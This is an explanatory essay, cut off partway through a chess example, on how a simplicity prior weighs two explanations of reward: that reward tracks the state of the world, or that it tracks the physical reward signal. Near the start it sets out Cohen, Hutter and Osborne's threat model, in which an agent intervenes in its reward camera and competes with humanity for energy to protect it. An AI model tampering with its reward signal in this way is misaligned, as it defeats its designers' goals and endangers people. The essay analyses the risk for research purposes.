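# What it costs to specify where a reward signal sits in an agent's world model

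## Two explanations of the same reward, and how a simplicity prior compares them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called an agent takes actions and receives observations along with a number, the reward. It learns from experience how its actions affect later rewards, then picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Designers use the number to stand for something they want, such as a won game or a satisfied customer, but some piece of equipment has to produce the number and carry it to the agent. An agent that forms beliefs about the source of its reward can therefore explain past reward in two ways. Reward may track the thing the designers wanted, or it may track the number the equipment carries.

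As long as the equipment works properly, both explanations predict the same rewards, so the agent must choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity. Some writers argue that simplicity counts against the equipment explanation, because a full statement of it must also specify where the equipment sits in the physical world, which may take as much information as describing the goal. Others argue that it needs no such extra information, or that both explanations need it. The disagreement is about how to measure the length of a hypothesis.

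### A box, a camera and two hypotheses

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that reward data leave an agent's goal ambiguous. People send a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and nothing it observes can prove this wrong.

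Their main example is a magic box. Michael Cohen explains in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* that the box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The box is magic in order to set aside a separate difficulty, that any real report on the state of the world might be flawed. To get the number to the agent, the designers point a camera at the box, run character-recognition software on the image, and pass the result to the agent as its reward. They give the agent no model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions change the number.

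Suppose the box shows 0.40 on Monday, 0.45 on Tuesday and 0.43 on Wednesday, and the agent receives exactly those rewards. The world-state hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the signal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model, because the box is far from the agent's computation and the camera is close to it. Other versions of the signal hypothesis are possible, since reward might instead equal the output of the character recognition software, the number that then travels down a wire, or the value in a certain memory cell of the agent's computer. If every stage has copied the number correctly, all of these hypotheses fit the record perfectly.

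An agent that accepts the signal hypothesis has a reason to take control of the signal, since it values a 1 that it puts in front of its own camera as much as a 1 on the box. Cohen and Hutter, who summarised the paper for The Conversation, argue that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would compete with people for all available energy so that it could protect its camera.

The comparison assumes an agent that has hypotheses about its reward, and training may not produce such agents. The interviewers at Hear This Idea raised this doubt, citing Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. They described a view on which training uses reward to select agents, much as a breeder selects dogs, and the selected agents need not represent reward or want it. Cohen replied with the example of an agent that enters one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must treat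 something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should do, and Cohen counts whatever plays that part as reward. He granted that a system trained for a narrow task might do it well without such reasoning. His reply therefore covers agents that must work out what to do as they go along, and the choice between the two hypotheses arises only for those agents.

### Description length and the universal prior

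Bayes' rule shows why the choice falls to the agent's prior beliefs. Write $W$ for the world-state hypothesis, $S$ for the signal hypothesis and $D$ for the data so far:

$$\frac{P(W\mid D)}{P(S\mid D)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(D\mid W)}{P(D\mid S)}$$

Both hypotheses predict the past rewards equally well, so the last fraction equals 1. The odds after a thousand days of faithful reporting are the same as the odds on the first morning. (An experiment that makes the box and the camera disagree would change this.)

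Where do the prior odds come from? One answer comes from Ray Solomonoff, whose work of 1964 helped to found algorithmic information theory. Take a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and call it the reference machine. The description length of a hypothesis, written $K$, is the number of bits in the shortest program that states the hypothesis on that machine. To state a hypothesis here is to compute the probabilities that it assigns to possible data. The universal prior then gives each hypothesis a weight that halves with every extra bit. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) writes it as a weighted sum over all the hypotheses $\nu$ in a very large class:

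$$\xi_U := \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu$$

The factor $2^{-K}$ can be read as the probability of producing one particular $K$-bit program by tossing a coin for each bit. Longer programs are less probable because more tosses have to come out right.

Suppose that the shortest statement of the world-state hypothesis takes 400 bits and the shortest statement of the signal hypothesis takes 410. These lengths are invented, and only their difference matters. The prior odds are $2^{-400}$ to $2^{-410}$, or 1,024 to 1 in favour of the world-state hypothesis. If the agent considers nothing else, it gives the signal hypothesis a probability of about one in a thousand. A 20-bit gap would give odds of about a million to 1, and a 30-bit gap about a billion to 1. Anything that adds the same number of bits to both hypotheses, such as a long account of physics that each of them needs, does not change the odds.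 The argument therefore depends on small items at the end of a description, and a few dozen bits can look decisive even when each hypothesis runs to many thousands.

The hypotheses in the sum form a broader class than ordinary probability distributions. They are "lower semicomputable semimeasures", which means that a program can approximate their probabilities from below, and that the probabilities may add up to less than 1 because a program may stop producing output at some point. A drawback of this breadth is that the predictions which follow from the prior are not even semicomputable, as shown by a proof that Sterkenburg (2026) reviews in *Solomonoff Induction*. A program can approach them in the limit, but its next approximation may be no better than its last. Description length is also uncomputable, so we can't simply calculate the gap in bits between the two reward hypotheses and have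 to argue about its size from what each description must contain.

### How far the count depends on the machine

Every description length is relative to a reference machine, in the way that the length of a computer program depends on the language. A language with a built-in command for "the number on the box" would make the world-state hypothesis very short. The invariance theorem limits this freedom. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every hypothesis $h$,

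$$|K_U(h)-K_V(h)|\le c$$

A program written for $V$ also runs on $U$ if it is preceded by a fixed piece of code that makes $U$ simulate $V$. The length of that code is a constant that depends on the two machines, not on the hypothesis.

This offers limited reassurance about the reward question, because the bit gap is a difference between two description lengths. Each length can shift by up to $c$ bits, so the gap can shift by up to $2c$. A gap of 10 bits on one machine may vanish or change sign on another. Sterkenburg notes in a footnote that the complexity per symbol converges to the same value on any two fixed machines as the data grow, but that the difference can be arbitrarily large if the data are fixed before the machines are chosen. A dispute over two given hypotheses is the second case, so someone free to choose the machine can produce any gap they want.

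*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), offers a defence in two parts.

It argues that the choice of machine matters only for short data, because predictions stop depending on the machine as the data grow longer. Even for short data, the choice matters less if existing knowledge, in the extreme all of science, is placed before the new observations. Longer data does not help here, since further days on which the box and the camera agree do not favour either hypothesis. Existing knowledge does help, because an agent that already has a detailed account of cameras and computers needs only the bits that a hypothesis adds to that account, and the arbitrary features of the machine matter less.

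The choice of universal machine matters more for agents that act than for pure prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when the universal prior predicts a deterministic computable sequence of bits, the sequence's complexity bounds the number of wrong predictions, so changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. It adds that no such theorem can hold for an agent that chooses what it will observe. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), such an agent does not explore enough and can therefore keep the bias of its prior indefinitely. Requiring a "natural" machine, for instance one that a standard machine can imitate with a short program, only moves the arbitrary choice to the standard machine.

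Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why the theory's predictions are reliable. The same family of priors has other mathematical representations in which description length plays no special part, and the predictions are reliable because the prior gives some weight to every hypothesis in the class. If he is right, the universal prior is a poor argument that agents ought to prefer short hypotheses. One can still ask what an agent would believe if it did prefer them, and the dispute over the signal's location concerns that question.

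### AIXI, and agents inside and outside their worlds

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised, is an idealised agent that joins the universal prior to planning. It considers every computable environment that could have produced its history, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it, the prior covers reward functions as well as environments, so simpler accounts of what produces reward start with exponentially more weight. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the rule in one line:

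$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k+\cdots+r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, $k$ is the present step and $m$ the last one, $U$ is the reference machine, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of a program $q$. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, given the actions, output exactly the observations and rewards in question. Since the sequence includes the past, a program that contradicts the agent's history contributes nothing. The square bracket holds the total reward from now on. The alternating maxima and sums choose the best action at each future step and average over the environment's possible responses. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so AIXI serves as a theoretical standard.

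In this formula, reward is only a symbol $r$ that a program outputs. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes the environment as a machine that reads the agent's actions from an input tape and writes observations and rewards on an output tape. This description includes no box or camera. If a program simulates a physical world, it must have a part that extracts a number from the simulation and writes it on the tape as reward. The literature calls the part that links a modelled world to the agent's inputs a bridge rule.

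AIXI is the standard example of a Cartesian agent, which stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed input and output channels. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons and does not suppose that the game is simulating him. Demski and Garrabrant call such a player Alexei and contrast him with Emmy, an embedded agent who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her computer, her sensors and the hardware that delivers her reward are all parts of the world she models. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and can reason about and alter herself. She also has no well-defined input and output channels, which is the feature that bears most directly on reward. The Cartesian formalism specifies in advance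 which symbols are the agent's input, whereas for an embedded agent, which physical events are its input is another fact about the world.

AIXI cannot simply be placed inside the world it models. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI considers only lower semicomputable environments but is not lower semicomputable itself, so it cannot consider a world that contains a second AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter survey several repairs. One adds a special "reflective" oracle to the class of hypotheses, which puts the agent and its environments on the same level of computability. A more radical one, by Orseau and Ring, treats the agent as just some of the bits on the environment's own tape. Wyeth and Hutter suspect that this last model assumes too little to be a useful theory, but it does make the problem of location clear, because describing such an agent requires specifying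 which bits it is. A real machine with a camera and a memory is already embedded in its environment, so applying AIXI's formula to it relies on a Cartesian idealisation. Some of the disagreement about location comes from how seriously people take that idealisation.

### The third assumption

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne do not claim that every reward learner will take the signal hypothesis seriously. Their argument rests on six assumptions, and the third concerns the prior. In Cohen's account on Hear This Idea, it is that the two hypotheses are about equally plausible beforehand, or at least that the world-state hypothesis is not far more plausible than the signal hypothesis. In terms of description length, let

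$$n = K(\text{signal})-K(\text{world-state})$$

so that the prior odds in favour of the world-state hypothesis are $2^n$ to 1. The assumption is then that $n$ is not large. It sets a limit in one direction only: if the signal hypothesis is the shorter of the two, $n$ is negative and the assumption holds easily. Cohen names no figure at which $n$ becomes too large. He says instead that the assumption can hold in one setting and fail in another, and he expects it to fail for an agent that only plays chess.

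Designers might be able to make the signal hypothesis more complex on purpose. One of the interviewers suggested showing the agent cases in which the camera's reading does not count. Cohen imagined a button that cancels the reward whenever someone presses it. The signal hypothesis would then have to become "reward equals what the camera sees, as long as nobody is pressing the button", which is a little longer, while the world-state hypothesis would not change. Enough such complications might make the signal hypothesis so much longer than the world-state hypothesis that the agent never considers it. Cohen did not claim that this would work, but he would like people to find out.

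Cohen expects the assumption to hold for agents that do varied work in the real world. Such an agent already has to understand computers, cameras and the infrastructure around them, so he says the hypothesis that reward comes from the camera no longer takes very many bits to represent. This is plausible for the concept of a camera, but a detailed world model contains many cameras, wires and memory cells, and the signal hypothesis is about a particular one. Specifying where that one is may take extra bits on top of the world model.

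## Why a description of the world does not say where the observer is

A world model can include every physical detail and still omit where the agent is, which the agent needs to know to predict what it will see next. Philosophers studied this gap in people in the 1970s. John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) describes how he followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Perry made several trips before he realised that he was that shopper. He had correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and that belief kept him searching. He stopped and rearranged his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

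Perry argues that no description of him can replace the word "I" here. Believing that John Perry was making a mess would only explain why he stopped if he also believed "I am John Perry", which contains the indexical again. A richer description, such as "the only bearded philosopher in this Safeway", has the same problem, and it could also make the belief false. If he had forgotten that he had shaved, he would be wrong that the bearded philosopher was making a mess but right that "I am making a mess". Perry calls beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is "locating beliefs". Two lost campers may accept all the same sentences in a guidebook and still disagree about which lake they are standing beside.

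In a more extreme case, Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know exactly which possible world they inhabit, and so know every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, and he concludes that the gods' missing knowledge is not knowledge of a proposition. He proposes that believing something means ascribing a property to oneself. To believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does, which either everyone in a given world has or no one does. In contrast, only one of the gods has the property of living on the tallest mountain. Lewis calls the self-ascription of properties belief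 *de se*, or belief about oneself.

Lewis also explains how someone can get out of this predicament. He borrows from Perry the case of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, who reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building without finding out who or where he is. He can't learn this from books alone, but he can also see what is around him. If his reading convinces him that exactly one person in the world has a view like his, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens in aisle five on the sixth floor, he can work out who and where he is. Similarly, an agent with a stream of observations can look for the place in its world model where those observations would occur.

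Some philosophers deny that beliefs about oneself raise any special problem. They treat these beliefs as cases of Gottlob Frege's puzzle, in which a person knows one thing under two names without realising that both name the same thing. An astronomer can know about the evening star and the morning star before learning that both are Venus, and on this view Perry had likewise thought of one shopper in two ways. Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information can resolve Frege's puzzle but cannot by itself resolve puzzles about who one is. Counting bits requires only a modest part of their position. One god will see manna leave his hand and the other will see a thunderbolt, but a full description of their world does not tell either god which he will see, so each needs one more bit to predict his own experience.

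### Cai's two hypotheses

An artificial agent has a further difficulty, because its data and its world model come in different forms. A camera outputs numbers, while a physical theory describes particles or fields. Bensinger's essay sequence *Naturalized Induction* (2020) poses the problem of designing an algorithm that predicts well while treating itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world it posits. Bensinger contrasts such "naturalized" reasoners with Cartesian ones. His standard example of a Cartesian reasoner is Solomonoff induction, which predicts using the universal prior.

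The sequence begins with a toy agent called Cai, which receives colours and has to predict the next ones. So far it has received four groups of four, where C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta:

$$\text{CYYM}\quad\text{CYYY}\quad\text{CYCM}\quad\text{CYYY}$$

Cai supposes it is the black tile in the middle of a three-by-three grid. Every tile is white, black or gray, and the tiles change from one moment to the next according to fixed laws. Cai takes each group of colours as a report on its four neighbours, in the order south, west, north, east. To make predictions from this picture, Cai needs both laws for the tiles and a bridge rule that translates tiles into colours.

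Hypothesis A has a simple bridge rule. Black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and gray tiles look magenta, in every direction. Under this rule, the third colour in each group shows that the northern tile was white, white, black and white again, so the grid's laws must turn a white tile black and then back to white. In Hypothesis A, neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile with a white tile on one side and a gray tile on the other turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.

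Hypothesis B keeps only the law that neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades. It explains the stray cyan with a longer bridge rule, which says that gray tiles to the north look cyan, as though they were black. Under this hypothesis, a gray tile passed through the northern position and Cai misperceived it. Both hypotheses fit all sixteen colours, but they imply different grids and will predict different colours later.

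Hypothesis B has shorter laws but a longer bridge rule than Hypothesis A, so choosing between them requires comparing their total lengths. In an invented example, the laws and starting grid take 50 bits in Hypothesis A and 30 in Hypothesis B, while the bridge rules take 10 and 18 bits. The totals are 60 and 48 bits, so the universal prior favours Hypothesis B by 12 bits, or 4,096 to 1. If the exception for northern grays were harder to state, so that Hypothesis B's bridge rule took 35 bits, the prior would favour Hypothesis A by 5 bits, or 32 to 1.

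This assumes that a bit of bridge rule should count exactly as much as a bit of physics, and the worry behind the example is that it may not. Let each bridge bit count $w$ times as much as a physical bit. On the first set of figures the totals become

$$A: 50+10w \qquad B: 30+18w$$

and the preference switches from Hypothesis B to Hypothesis A when $w$ passes 2.5. Extreme values of $w$ give absurd results. If bridge rules are nearly free, an agent can believe that the universe is a single apricot and that an enormous rulebook translates its atoms into everything the agent has ever seen. If they are very expensive, the agent will prefer a world made of objects just like its own sensations, which for Cai would be a world of coloured patches, because such a world needs almost no translation. Nothing in Cai's data shows which value of $w$ is correct.

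The designers could avoid the choice by building in one bridge rule and forbidding the agent to revise it, but they would have to be certain how the agent's data arise from physical events and remain right after every repair and upgrade. Even an agent that had examined its own transistors under a microscope would have to learn whether a high voltage stands for a 1 or a 0.

### The bridge rule inside a program

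Solomonoff induction contains no separate slot for a bridge rule. A program that predicts the agent's data by simulating a physical world does four things in outline:

1. It computes the state of the simulated world, $S(t)$, at each time $t$.
2. It finds the agent's machine within that state.
3. It reads the physical quantities at the machine's inputs, such as the voltages on certain pins.
4. It converts them into symbols and writes the symbols on the output tape.

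The last three steps make up a subroutine $f$, and the program's output at time $t$ is $f(S(t))$. The subroutine is the bridge rule. Finding the machine is usually the part that requires a location, while the conversion may be as short as "high voltage means 1". If the program consists of a physics part and a bridge part, its weight under the universal prior is

$$2^{-(\ell_{\text{physics}}+\ell_{\text{bridge}})}=2^{-\ell_{\text{physics}}}\times 2^{-\ell_{\text{bridge}}}$$

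where $\ell$ is length in bits. This fixes $w$ at 1. If coin tosses produce the program, a toss is just as likely to come out wrong in the physics part as in the bridge part. That gives a definite exchange rate between the two, but it does not show that the rate is the right one, so anyone who doubts the coin-tossing picture can doubt the rate as well.

Such a program does not contain the word "my". The subroutine picks out a machine by its position or features, as an outsider would. The induction method then compares the program's output with the agent's own data. This treats the output as a prediction of what *this* agent receives, which supplies the indexical that Perry could not eliminate. Later disagreements about the signal hypothesis are partly about whether it can use this indexical, which adds nothing to the program's length, or has to specify the signal's location from the outside.

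### Hutter's observer process

Hutter had counted the two parts separately years before he and his co-authors wrote about reward. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, asks how to judge theories that claim to describe the whole universe. He writes such a theory as a program $q$ that generates the universe's history as a string of bits, $u^q$. A second program $s$, the observer process, reads that string and extracts what one observer sees:

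$$\mathrm{UTM}(s,\,u^q)=o^{sq}$$

UTM is a universal Turing machine, a standard form of the reference machine, and $o^{sq}$ is the resulting sequence of observations. To avoid disputes about human perception, Hutter lets a video camera stand in for the observer. The program $s$ then has to specify where the camera is, which way it points and what it can register. Among all pairs $(q,s)$ that reproduce the observations made so far, his rule selects the pair with the smallest value of

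$$\text{Length}(q)+\text{Length}(s)$$

Without the second term, Hutter's criterion would favor a theory that predicts nothing. A very short program can print the whole numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on), as one endless string. This string contains every finite pattern of bits, including a complete record of our universe at whatever resolution we choose, so the program would count as a shorter theory than any in physics. But it predicts nothing until we specify where in the string we are, and for nearly all patterns that address is about as long as the pattern itself. The pattern 1011, for instance, is the eleventh number in the list, and eleven in binary is 1011. Some patterns also appear earlier, across the joins between numbers, but only a few can have much shorter addresses, because there are far fewer short addresses than long patterns. The observer process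 would therefore have to contain the record of our universe to find it in the string, which in Hutter's account makes this the longest complete theory even though its program is the shortest.

A less extreme case is a multiverse that runs every computable universe in parallel. It too has a short program, but to locate ourselves in it we have to specify which program generates our universe. Hutter shows that the total is then only a constant longer than an ordinary theory plus its observer process. This limits what anyone can gain by proposing a larger and simpler world, because the bits removed from the theory are needed to specify the location.

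The history of astronomy provides Hutter's main illustration. When the Sun replaced the Earth at the centre of the model, the theory of planetary motion became simpler, but astronomers then had to specify which planet they were observing from. To pick out one of eight planets takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. They also needed a coordinate transformation to turn motions around the Sun into positions in the Earth's sky. Take the astronomical tables available in 1600 as the data, and suppose for the moment that both models fit them perfectly. With $G$ for the Earth-centred and $H$ for the Sun-centred model, Hutter's rule prefers the Sun-centred one exactly when

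$$\text{Length}(q^G)-\text{Length}(q^H)>\text{Length}(s^H)-\text{Length}(s^G)$$

The theory must become shorter by more than the observer process becomes longer. The two models did not fit the observations equally well. Hutter accounts for errors by adding to each theory a table of the observations it gets wrong. The Earth-centred model needs the longer table, so he concludes that the Sun-centred model is clearly superior. As in Cai's case, a more complicated translation allows simpler laws.

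Hutter then extends the count to the modern universe. He estimates that about $3\times10^{22}$ stars have ever existed, so specifying the Sun's place in a list sorted by date of birth takes about 75 bits. Specifying the Earth takes another 3 bits, and specifying one person among 7 billion takes 33, for a total of 111. He guesses that a naive program for the known laws of physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest one might be a tenth of that. Even at the shorter length, the location accounts for less than one per cent of the whole description. Hutter calls such penalties tiny compared with the differences in predictive power between theories.

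The number of bits needed to specify a location is tiny when choosing between theories that predict different things. But the two reward hypotheses predict the same rewards as long as the equipment works, so no difference in predictive power can outweigh those bits. If one hypothesis needed 111 bits that the other did not, the prior odds against it would be about $2.6\times10^{33}$ to 1. Whether either hypothesis needs anywhere near that many depends on what its world model already contains.

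### One observer among many

A similar idea developed on an internet mailing list about multiverses. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) described a way to measure how likely you are to find yourself in a given situation, which he credited to a proposal by Wei Dai. The approach is called UDASSA, which a separate note, *Summary of UDASSA*, expands as "Universal Distribution plus absolute self selection assumption". The universal distribution is the universal prior applied to patterns of information, and the weight it gives a pattern is called the pattern's measure. Under the self-selection assumption, you treat your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, so moments with more measure are more likely to be yours.

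A program that listed the contents of a moment of human experience would be very long, because the experience is a complicated pattern. *Summary of UDASSA* suggests that most of the moment's measure comes from programs in two parts, one that generates a universe in which observers evolve and another that finds one of those observers and outputs its experience. This is Hutter's pair $(q,s)$, applied to experiences instead of physical theories. UDASSA adds the weights of all the programs that output a given moment, whereas Hutter selects the shortest pair. The two methods usually agree closely because the shortest programs dominate the sum.

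The cost of finding one observer follows from a simple count. Suppose the universe takes $L$ bits and contains $N$ similar observers. A routine of $c$ bits searches the universe for observers of this type and puts them in order, and a number of $\log_2 N$ bits then says which one to read. The weight of this description of one observer is

$$2^{-(L+c+\log_2 N)}=\frac{2^{-(L+c)}}{N}$$

Locating one of $N$ observers therefore takes about $\log_2 N$ bits plus a constant. Doubling the number of observers adds one bit and halves the weight of each, so the total weight of all $N$ stays at $2^{-(L+c)}$. According to Finney, a universe's contribution to a moment of experience depends on the universe's measure and on the fraction of its resources that the moment uses. A moment that uses a millionth of the resources takes about 20 bits to locate, since $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000\approx 20$. How to count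 several copies of one observer is a further question, which also arises when a reward signal has copies.

Finney draws concrete predictions from this. The universe should not be much bigger than it has to be for people to exist, there should not be vastly more aliens than humans, and the whole future should not contain vastly more people than are alive now. In each case, a larger population would make it less likely that any one member is you. Hutter's discussion of cosmology casts some doubt on the prediction about size, because inflation models imply that the whole universe is vastly larger than the part we can see. However, the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the size, so a much larger universe can still be favored if its laws are simple enough.

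### Too many branches

Finney himself saw a serious difficulty in quantum mechanics. In the many-worlds interpretation, the universe splits at every quantum event, and each possible outcome occurs in some branch. The laws are short, but the number of branches grows exponentially. The locating program must also specify the observer's branch, which Finney says makes it enormous rather than small. Each observer's share of such a universe is close to zero. Finney notes that Dai raised this objection first.

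Finney considers a few ways out and finds none of them very attractive. One is that most branches contain the same people after all, so our share is larger than it looks. He calls this absurd or bizarre, though not impossible. Another is that the many-worlds interpretation is false and each quantum event has a single outcome, which the program for the universe then has to supply. If the outcomes are truly random, the program needs a random bit for each event and also becomes enormous. Finney therefore supposes that they come from a pseudo-random number generator, a short rule whose output only looks random. Almost everything that has ever happened would then follow from a short seed fixed before the Big Bang.

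The comparison gives no reason to prefer either the many-worlds interpretation or one with single, truly random outcomes. After $n$ two-way events that leave a trace in the observer's data, the many-worlds program needs about $n$ bits to specify the branch, and the single-outcome program needs about $n$ bits to list the outcomes. As in Hutter's multiverse, the bits have moved from one part of the program to the other. A pseudo-random generator would need fewer bits than either, but only if the data really have such a short source, and there is no sign of one in physics. The difficulty therefore arises for random data in general. A hypothesis that assigns probabilities to outcomes instead of listing them has an equivalent penalty, since it gives probability $2^{-n}$ to the sequence that occurs.

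### Objections to pricing locations

UDASSA has other consequences that many people will find hard to accept. Suppose a million people wake up in identical rooms with numbers on the doors, and the locating program identifies a room by its number. Ordinary codes that mark where each number ends use fewer bits for small numbers than for large ones. One such code uses $2\lfloor\log_2 i\rfloor+1$ bits for the number $i$, which gives 1 bit for room 1, 7 bits for room 10 and 39 bits for room 1,000,000. Under UDASSA, each person should then be 64 times as confident of being in room 1 as of being in room 10. This seems wrong, because the people in the two rooms are equally real and the number on a door doesn't affect who anyone is.

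With a finite number of rooms, the program can count them and give each one an address of the same length, 20 bits for a million rooms, which restores equal shares. With infinitely many rooms, equal shares are impossible, because positive shares would add up to infinity and shares of zero would add up to zero. Some observers therefore have to get more weight than others. A code like the one above gives weights that total exactly 1, which is an advantage over rules that treat all observers equally, since those rules fail in infinite worlds. This advantage does not fully answer the objection, because even in a finite world someone next to a unique landmark may have a shorter address than everyone else and so get a larger share.

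If short addresses are what count, it is unclear why anyone should expect to be a person rather than a quark, which is much easier to specify in the language of physics. *Summary of UDASSA* concedes that its principle seems to allow that you might be a table or the number 3, so it considers only things similar in nature and complexity to ourselves. This restriction makes UDASSA usable, but it is an extra assumption that does not come from the universal distribution. An agent that uses Solomonoff induction to predict its inputs doesn't need the assumption, because its data already rule out any program that outputs the history of a quark.

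The division into a universe and a location may also be artificial. The shortest program might mix the two so thoroughly that no separate part gives the location, or it might reuse the code for the laws of physics as coordinates. But by a standard theorem, the shortest description of a pair of things is as long as the shortest description of one plus the shortest description of the other given the first, up to a small correction. For any particular universe and observer, the number of bits needed to specify the location is therefore well defined, however the program arranges the two. It is the number of extra bits needed to describe the observer once the universe has been described. The theorem does not establish whether the shortest program for someone's experience simulates a universe at all, and *Summary of UDASSA* offers only a strong suspicion that it does.

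A more practical objection is that nobody knows what the shortest locating program looks like. It might search by position, by physical structure or by some property that no one has thought of, and the answer may depend on the reference machine. A figure of 33 bits for a given observer therefore assumes one way of searching. An explicit method such as Hutter's sorted list gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest program. Counting gives a lower bound for most observers, because there are only so many short binary strings. Among $N$ observers, fewer than one in $2^k$ can have an address more than $k$ bits shorter than $\log_2 N$. In a population of 7 billion, fewer than one person in a thousand can have an address shorter than about 23 bits. This holds on every reference machine, although the exceptions may be different people on different machines.

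The rule of $\log_2 N$ is therefore reliable only for typical members of a large group. If a reward register is one of billions of similar memory cells, specifying its address should take about 30 bits or more. But if the cell already stands out in the agent's world model for some other reason, we can infer very little from $N$ about how many bits are needed.

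## The case that pointing at the register costs as much as describing the goal

In their article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter say that an agent should consider both explanations of its reward plausible unless it has strong innate convictions about minor details of the world. A simplicity prior might amount to such a conviction if the signal's address makes the signal hypothesis much longer than the world-state hypothesis. In its strongest form, the argument for this has four premises:

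1. The signal hypothesis is a claim about a physical object.
2. The world contains many objects of the same kind, so the hypothesis has to pick out one of them.
3. Picking one out takes bits, and a simplicity prior counts these bits like any others.
4. Some goals take fewer bits than this to state.

If the designers have such a goal in mind, the signal hypothesis is the longer of the two. If it is long enough by comparison, the third assumption of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne fails, and the agent has little reason to test whether its reward comes from the camera.

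No single text seems to set out the whole argument. The first three premises come from work on naturalized induction, and the fourth comes from Cohen's remarks about chess.

### Where the premises come from

If an agent is embedded in its world, its reward signal is a physical object like any other. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue in Bensinger's sequence, suggests why people might overlook the information needed to specify a location. It discusses whether AIXI could come to expect its own death. A program that reproduces the agent's past data and then prints "DEATH" forever is always longer than some program that reproduces the data and continues with more of the same. Death seems like a simple hypothesis to us only because we already know that we are embedded in the world. Similarly, "reward is what the camera sees" may sound short because the person saying it can point at the camera.

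*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel's mathematical theory of agents inside their worlds, explains why the hypothesis must pick out an object. Modern physics gives no observer a privileged position, so a bridge rule has to supply the location. Kosoy and Appel add that a bridge rule linking the agent's observations to a computer is about as hard to specify as one linking them to a random clump of dust in space. A Cartesian agent therefore starts out finding it about as plausible that it is the dust as that it is the computer.

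*Building Phenomenological Bridges*, the essay that introduces Cai's two hypotheses, includes the premise that these bits count like any others. *AIXI and Existential Despair*, a post on the forum Less Wrong from no later than December 2011, is an early attempt to quantify the length of a bridge rule. In its thought experiment, an approximation of AIXI sits in an indestructible box with one input wire and one output wire. The post assumes that a program that already describes the universe needs another 10,000 bits to define the signals on the two wires.

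The post uses this figure to compare two models that predict the same data. In one, the agent's choices set the voltage on the output wire. In the other, physics alone determines everything, including that voltage, and the model ignores the agent's choices. The post estimates that the second model is about 10,000 bits shorter because it doesn't have to specify where those choices enter the world. An agent that believed the second model would think its actions made no difference, and the post predicts that its behaviour would become erratic.

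The post's author told commenters that the 10,000 bits cover both an address and the procedures for reading one wire and setting the other at a particular sequence of times. One commenter pointed out that the second model still has to locate the input wire, so it saves only the extra bits needed to find the output wire. The author agreed that this number was probably a good deal lower but thought it was still large enough for the argument. When another commenter asked what justified the 10,000-bit figure, the author replied that it was an assumption, and a very generous one if the world follows simple physical laws.

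The post therefore supports the claim that specifying a wire takes bits, but it gives little evidence about how many and doesn't compare that number with the length of a goal. Kosoy and Appel think that a bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. If Hutter's lower guess of 16,000 bits for those laws is right, the bridge rule would be even longer than the post assumed. But much of the rule would translate physical states into symbols, and a goal such as "the number on the box" also needs a translation from particles to numbers.

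### Chess without a planet

Chess is a clear example of a goal that is easier to describe than its reward signal. On Hear This Idea, Cohen compares two hypotheses an agent might consider. The first is "I get reward when I win at chess." The second is that the agent is on Earth, a computer there is simulating a chess game, and reward arrives when that computer evaluates the game as a win for the agent. Cohen thinks the second is so much more complex that a rational agent would spend no time testing it. Testing it would also be hard because the agent can act only by moving pieces, and Cohen wonders which pawn moves would send a message to the people watching.

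A program for the world-state hypothesis can keep track of a board, apply the rules and output a reward when the agent's side wins. The only location-like information it needs is which side the agent plays, which takes one bit. A program for the signal hypothesis has to generate a world with a computer in it, find the computer and read the result it recorded for the game.

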